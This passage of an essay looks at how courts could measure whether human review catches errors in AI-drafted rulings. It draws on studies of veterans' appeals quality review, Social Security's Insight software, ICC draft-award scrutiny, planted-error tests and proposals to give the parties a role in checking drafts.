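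Because the selection was random, researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions as in a drug trial. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) did so with more than 500,000 cases. If the review removed errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court above the Board should have sent fewer of them back, but neither happened. A companion paper by the same team (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) describes the estimates as precise, so too little data is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

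The reviewers missed, or chose not to record, most of what the court objected to. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article two of the researchers wrote for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that the team found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the rate at which the court found it in the same decisions. By the court's standard, the team therefore detected at most about 17% of this kind of error. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed or returned three-quarters of them. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so the share of bad decisions among all those the team passed may differ.

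The researchers blame the Board's incentives. The Board used the team's findings to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, so every error the team recorded made the Board look worse. The Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94% accuracy. David Ames, who ran the review office before co-writing the study, told Stanford News that his attorneys had been "producing an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, 2019).

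An accuracy rate also depends on what counts as an error. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Board looked less accurate than it was because it counted faults in format that would never lead a court to reverse a decision. Leaving those faults out would have raised the rate without making the decisions any better.

A later audit, GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), also found that judges could ignore the reviewers' memos about errors in drafts, and that the Board did not track whether anyone had corrected the errors. The reviewers looked only for errors they considered "undebatable", and most of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. In the 2022 financial year, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts (8.1%) under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems.

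If judges correct only a share c of the errors that the second review finds, the last part of the formula therefore becomes (1 − c × d2). For example, if the review finds 60% of errors and judges correct half of those, it removes 30% of errors, the same as a review that finds 30% and has them all corrected.

In the audit, 26% of the errors that reviewers recorded over three years were failures to address an issue or an argument for the claim. The reviewers worked from checklists, so a clerk who checks an AI draft against a list of the parties' arguments has a reasonable chance of finding such omissions too.

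The Board's attorneys checked drafts that a judge had already signed, so its experience isn't a direct test of two-stage review. A judge may be more willing to change an AI draft than a decision of her own. But the Board gave able lawyers time to look for errors, and its decisions got no better by any measure the researchers had, so a court shouldn't assume that a second reader helps.

### Social Security's software for draft decisions

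The US Social Security Administration, whose judges decide whether people are too disabled to work, was using software to screen draft rulings years before ChatGPT existed. A judge typically gives instructions to a decision writer, who prepares a draft and returns it for review. A program called Insight flags possible problems in the draft.

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that Insight checks for about 30 kinds of problem. Some checks compare the draft with the agency's own records. For example, if a draft relies on a rule for people of a certain age, Insight can look up the applicant's date of birth to check that the rule applies. A program that read only the draft couldn't catch a misapplied age rule unless the draft contradicted itself.

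The agency's appeals office also uses Insight, on decisions that judges have already issued. An analyst examines each decision and makes a recommendation, and an appeals judge either accepts the analyst's work or sends it back. The agency's auditors described the results in *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA OIG, 2019). In a study of about 50,000 cases, analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Appeals judges sent back 12.6% of cases from analysts who used Insight and 21.5% of cases from those who didn't.

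These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The analysts could choose whether to use Insight, so those who used it more may have been more careful, or analysts may have used it on simpler cases. The lower return rate may mean that the analysts' work was better, or that the appeals judges looked less closely at work the software had checked.

Another internal study found that Insight's flags for two kinds of problem were correct more than 86% of the time. That is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many problems Insight missed. One employee told the auditors about finding several legal errors in a decision where Insight had flagged none.

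The use of Insight on unissued drafts is the closest parallel to screening an AI draft, but it has the least evidence. Staff ran the program 6,636 times on drafts between April and August 2018. The agency didn't compare those drafts with others or track whether the appeals office returned fewer of the resulting decisions, so the auditors couldn't tell whether Insight had helped. By then the agency had spent more than $3.4 million on it. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues, one of whom had helped run the appeals office, still described formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy as limited.

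A court that buys a drafting tool could avoid this by having clerks use the checker on a random half of drafts for the first few months, because once they use it on every draft, the court has no drafts without it for comparison.

### Form and substance in international arbitration

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which runs one of the world's main systems of business arbitration, separates the two kinds of review in its written rules. Under the ICC (2021) rules, arbitrators must submit each draft award to the ICC's own court before they sign it. The court can require changes to the award's form. It can also draw the arbitrators' attention to points of substance, but they remain free to decide those points themselves. They can't issue the award until the court has approved its form.

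Courts that use AI drafts could borrow the ICC rule's division of power. A clerk could hold back any order that cites a case nobody can find, but could only raise doubts about the reasoning, so the decision would stay with the judge. A court would have to define form and substance more exactly than the ICC rule does, since it isn't obvious which category a fabricated citation belongs to.

The ICC court approved 577 draft awards in 2024, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), and 607 in 2025, according to the ICC's *2025 DRS Statistics* (2026). These figures measure the volume of work but not its effect, because a court could approve 607 drafts without reading them. The ICC does not appear to publish how many drafts it sends back or how often arbitrators change their reasoning after a comment on substance.

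Reviewing every award also makes the review hard to evaluate, since there are no unreviewed ICC awards to compare them with. The veterans' board reviewed only one draft in 20, which helped few veterans but let researchers discover that the review wasn't working.

### Planting errors in test drafts

The most direct way to measure both reviews is to put known errors into AI drafts and count how many the reviewers find. A court could do this with drafts for closed cases. Experienced lawyers would add the errors, clerks would screen the drafts as usual, and judges would review them without knowing which were faulty. Some drafts should be sound, because otherwise a judge who rejected every draft would get a perfect score.

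Each faulty draft should contain only one serious error, because reviewers may stop after finding the first. An employee quoted in NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* said that attorneys under time pressure sent cases back as soon as they found one mistake instead of reviewing the whole file.

The same test can measure how trust affects a judge's review. Half of the judges, chosen at random, would get a draft with a clerk's note saying the citations are correct, and the other half would get the same draft without the note. Since both groups review the same errors, a large difference in what they find would almost certainly come from the note.

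Such a test needs more reviews than a small court can supply. If judges found 10 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 27% to 73%. A court would need about 95 reviews in each group, all of drafts with substantive errors, to distinguish reliably between the 50% and 30% in the invented example. Several courts that use the same tool could share the work.

People who know they are being tested also tend to read more carefully, so the results would probably overstate how many errors they normally catch. Mixing faulty drafts into live work would avoid this, but reviewers could miss one, and somebody could lose a case because of it. That risk isn't worth taking for a slightly better estimate. Planted errors are also limited to those somebody thought of, so they can't include failing to cite a precedent that everyone has forgotten.

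### Deciding a sample of cases again

A court can find out what its reviews have missed by drawing a random sample of signed rulings and having someone decide the cases again. The new reviewer should get the parties' papers but not the ruling, and should write down an outcome and brief reasons before comparing them with the ruling. Otherwise the ruling will influence the reviewer, as the AI draft may have influenced the judge.

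*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) draws on the experience of US government agencies. It recommends that such programmes review random samples of cases, plus extra cases from categories that seem likely to go wrong. Reviewers need enough experience for judges to respect them and enough independence to be frank, which rules out anyone whose job depends on the judge. The reviewers' consistency also needs checking, for instance by having two of them assess the same case.

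If the court has saved the AI draft and the version that staff screened, the reviewer can trace each error back and see who could have caught it. The court can then estimate d1 and d2 from real work.

If two reviewers work separately, a court can also estimate roughly how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the errors, the total is about 30. Together the two found 25, so about five remain. The true number will be higher if some errors are hard for both reviewers to spot.

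The main drawback is the time this takes. The veterans' board samples about 300 drafts a month to estimate its monthly accuracy rate with a margin of error of five percentage points. If deciding a case again took four hours, 300 cases would take one lawyer more than half a working year.

Disagreement is also weak evidence of error. Ho and colleagues mention two Social Security judges in the same office, with similar cases, who granted 89% and 19% of claims. A ruling's score could depend heavily on which of them decided the case again. The reviewers could count only the errors that the original judge admits when shown them, but some judges never admit any.

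### Editing logs and reversal rates

Software can record how long a judge had a draft open, which sources she opened and what she changed. Glaze and colleagues recommend such automatic logging because it requires no effort from staff, but they warn that it raises ethical and even legal questions. They suggest that managers promise not to use the data to evaluate individual performance.

A log can show that a judge signed a 20-page ruling after 90 seconds without opening a single case, but not that she read the file on paper the night before or left the draft open during lunch. Neither reading time nor the number of edits is a good target. If a court set a minimum reading time, for example, some judges would just leave the window open for longer.

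Logs would be more useful alongside planted errors. If judges who open the cited cases find many more of the planted errors, the share of cases opened is an easy measure for a court to follow all year. Otherwise, the court can stop collecting it.

Courts already have reversal rates as a measure, but these could easily mislead them. In the invented example, suppose the losing side successfully appeals 30% of the rulings with technical errors, which are easy to spot, and 10% of those with substantive errors. The judge working alone would have 11 rulings reversed. After screening, the trusting judge would have only four reversed, so the court would probably conclude that its new system was a success, even though her rulings contain eight more substantive errors.

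Ho and colleagues list other reasons for caution. In benefits cases, a person who wrongly receives money has no reason to appeal. An appellate court may also defer to the original judge on the facts. They cite one study in which errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in cases overall. Reversals are still worth tracking, because a sudden cluster on one legal point may reveal a fault in the drafting tool.

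### The objection from judicial independence

Whoever scores a judge's decisions can influence them. Ho and colleagues describe Bellmon Review, a programme the Social Security Administration began in the early 1980s. It initially reviewed the decisions of the judges most inclined to grant benefits. These judges could avoid scrutiny by refusing more claims, whether or not the refusals were right. Lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the programme.

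Courts have even more reason to worry than agencies do, because their judges often have to rule on the government itself.

A court can count how many corrections its judges accept without telling them how to rule. Officials at the veterans' board told GAO that they weren't sure it would be useful to track whether judges corrected the errors in the memos, because judges have the final say on benefits. GAO rightly disagreed, since without that count the Board couldn't know whether its review had any effect.

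A court could protect its judges by randomly sampling decisions from all of them, publishing results only for the court as a whole, and giving each judge her own results in private. The disadvantage is that nobody else would learn which judge signs every draft unread. Keeping individual results private is reasonable for substantive errors, because the reviewers may themselves be wrong about them. Since judges don't need the freedom to cite nonexistent cases, this privacy is harder to justify for fabricated citations.

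### The parties as a further check

The losing side found most of the errors in published rulings, and the parties should be especially good at noticing omissions. Ana Ruiz's lawyer would immediately notice that a ruling had ignored the argument about the altered time records, and would object if the ruling demanded proof too early.

A tentative ruling lets the parties object while the judge can still change the text. If they catch half of the 32 errors that the trusting judge left, and she corrects those, 16 remain. But a judge who expects the parties to find any problems may read the draft less carefully before she releases it, just as she may when she trusts the technical screening.

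The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator gives the parties a more limited role. They check the AI's summary of their submissions, which Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes as a way to confirm that the system understood the case. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties do not see the draft award. They can therefore correct a summary that omits an argument, but only the human arbitrator can correct a bad answer to that argument before the award is final. The association reports that early tests resolved disputes 20–25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%, but it does not report how many errors the parties or the arbitrators caught.

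*The agentic referee* (Schwartz, 2026), written by a California judge, proposes a much larger role for the parties. Its example is a dispute over which documents and answers one side must give the other before trial. Motions in these disputes can involve hundreds of separate requests, and in Schwartz's former department the first free hearing date was more than four months away. If both sides agreed, an AI system would read the motion papers and propose a ruling on each request. Both sides would see the whole proposal and could object to any part of it. The judge would then decide the disputed parts independently.

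The proposal is more open than most current uses of AI in courts, since the parties agree to it and see what the AI wrote. In ordinary two-stage review, an error survives only if both reviewers miss it. Here, the judge looks only at what a party has challenged, so an error survives if the parties miss it or if the judge wrongly rejects their objection. To use invented figures again, if the parties object to 80 of 100 errors and the judge corrects 90% of those, 28 errors remain. If the judge also read the unchallenged parts and found half of the errors there, 18 would remain.

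Schwartz recognises the conflict with California's rules, which expect judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI material. Having the judge check every proposed ruling before the parties saw it would use up most of the time saved. Schwartz argues that testing the tool in advance, letting both sides object and having a judge decide the objections might together count as reasonable steps. This is plausible for a dispute over documents between two companies with good lawyers. Schwartz would exclude the most severe penalties, such as ending a case because one side withheld evidence, and any case where one side has no lawyer or is badly outmatched.

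The last exclusion removes a large share of the people who most need protection from errors. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe a civil justice system in which people without lawyers are everywhere and the rate of wrong decisions is unconstitutionally high. They argue that fairness must include how courts organise their own work as well as the chances they give people to object. In Los Angeles debt cases, defendants seldom respond, so a tentative ruling would usually reach nobody who could challenge it.

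Even well-matched parties may leave a proposed ruling unchallenged because it is right, because both missed a mistake, or because objecting would have cost more than it was worth. A court that tried Schwartz's idea could check whether unchallenged rulings are right by having a judge decide one in ten of those requests without seeing the AI's answer.
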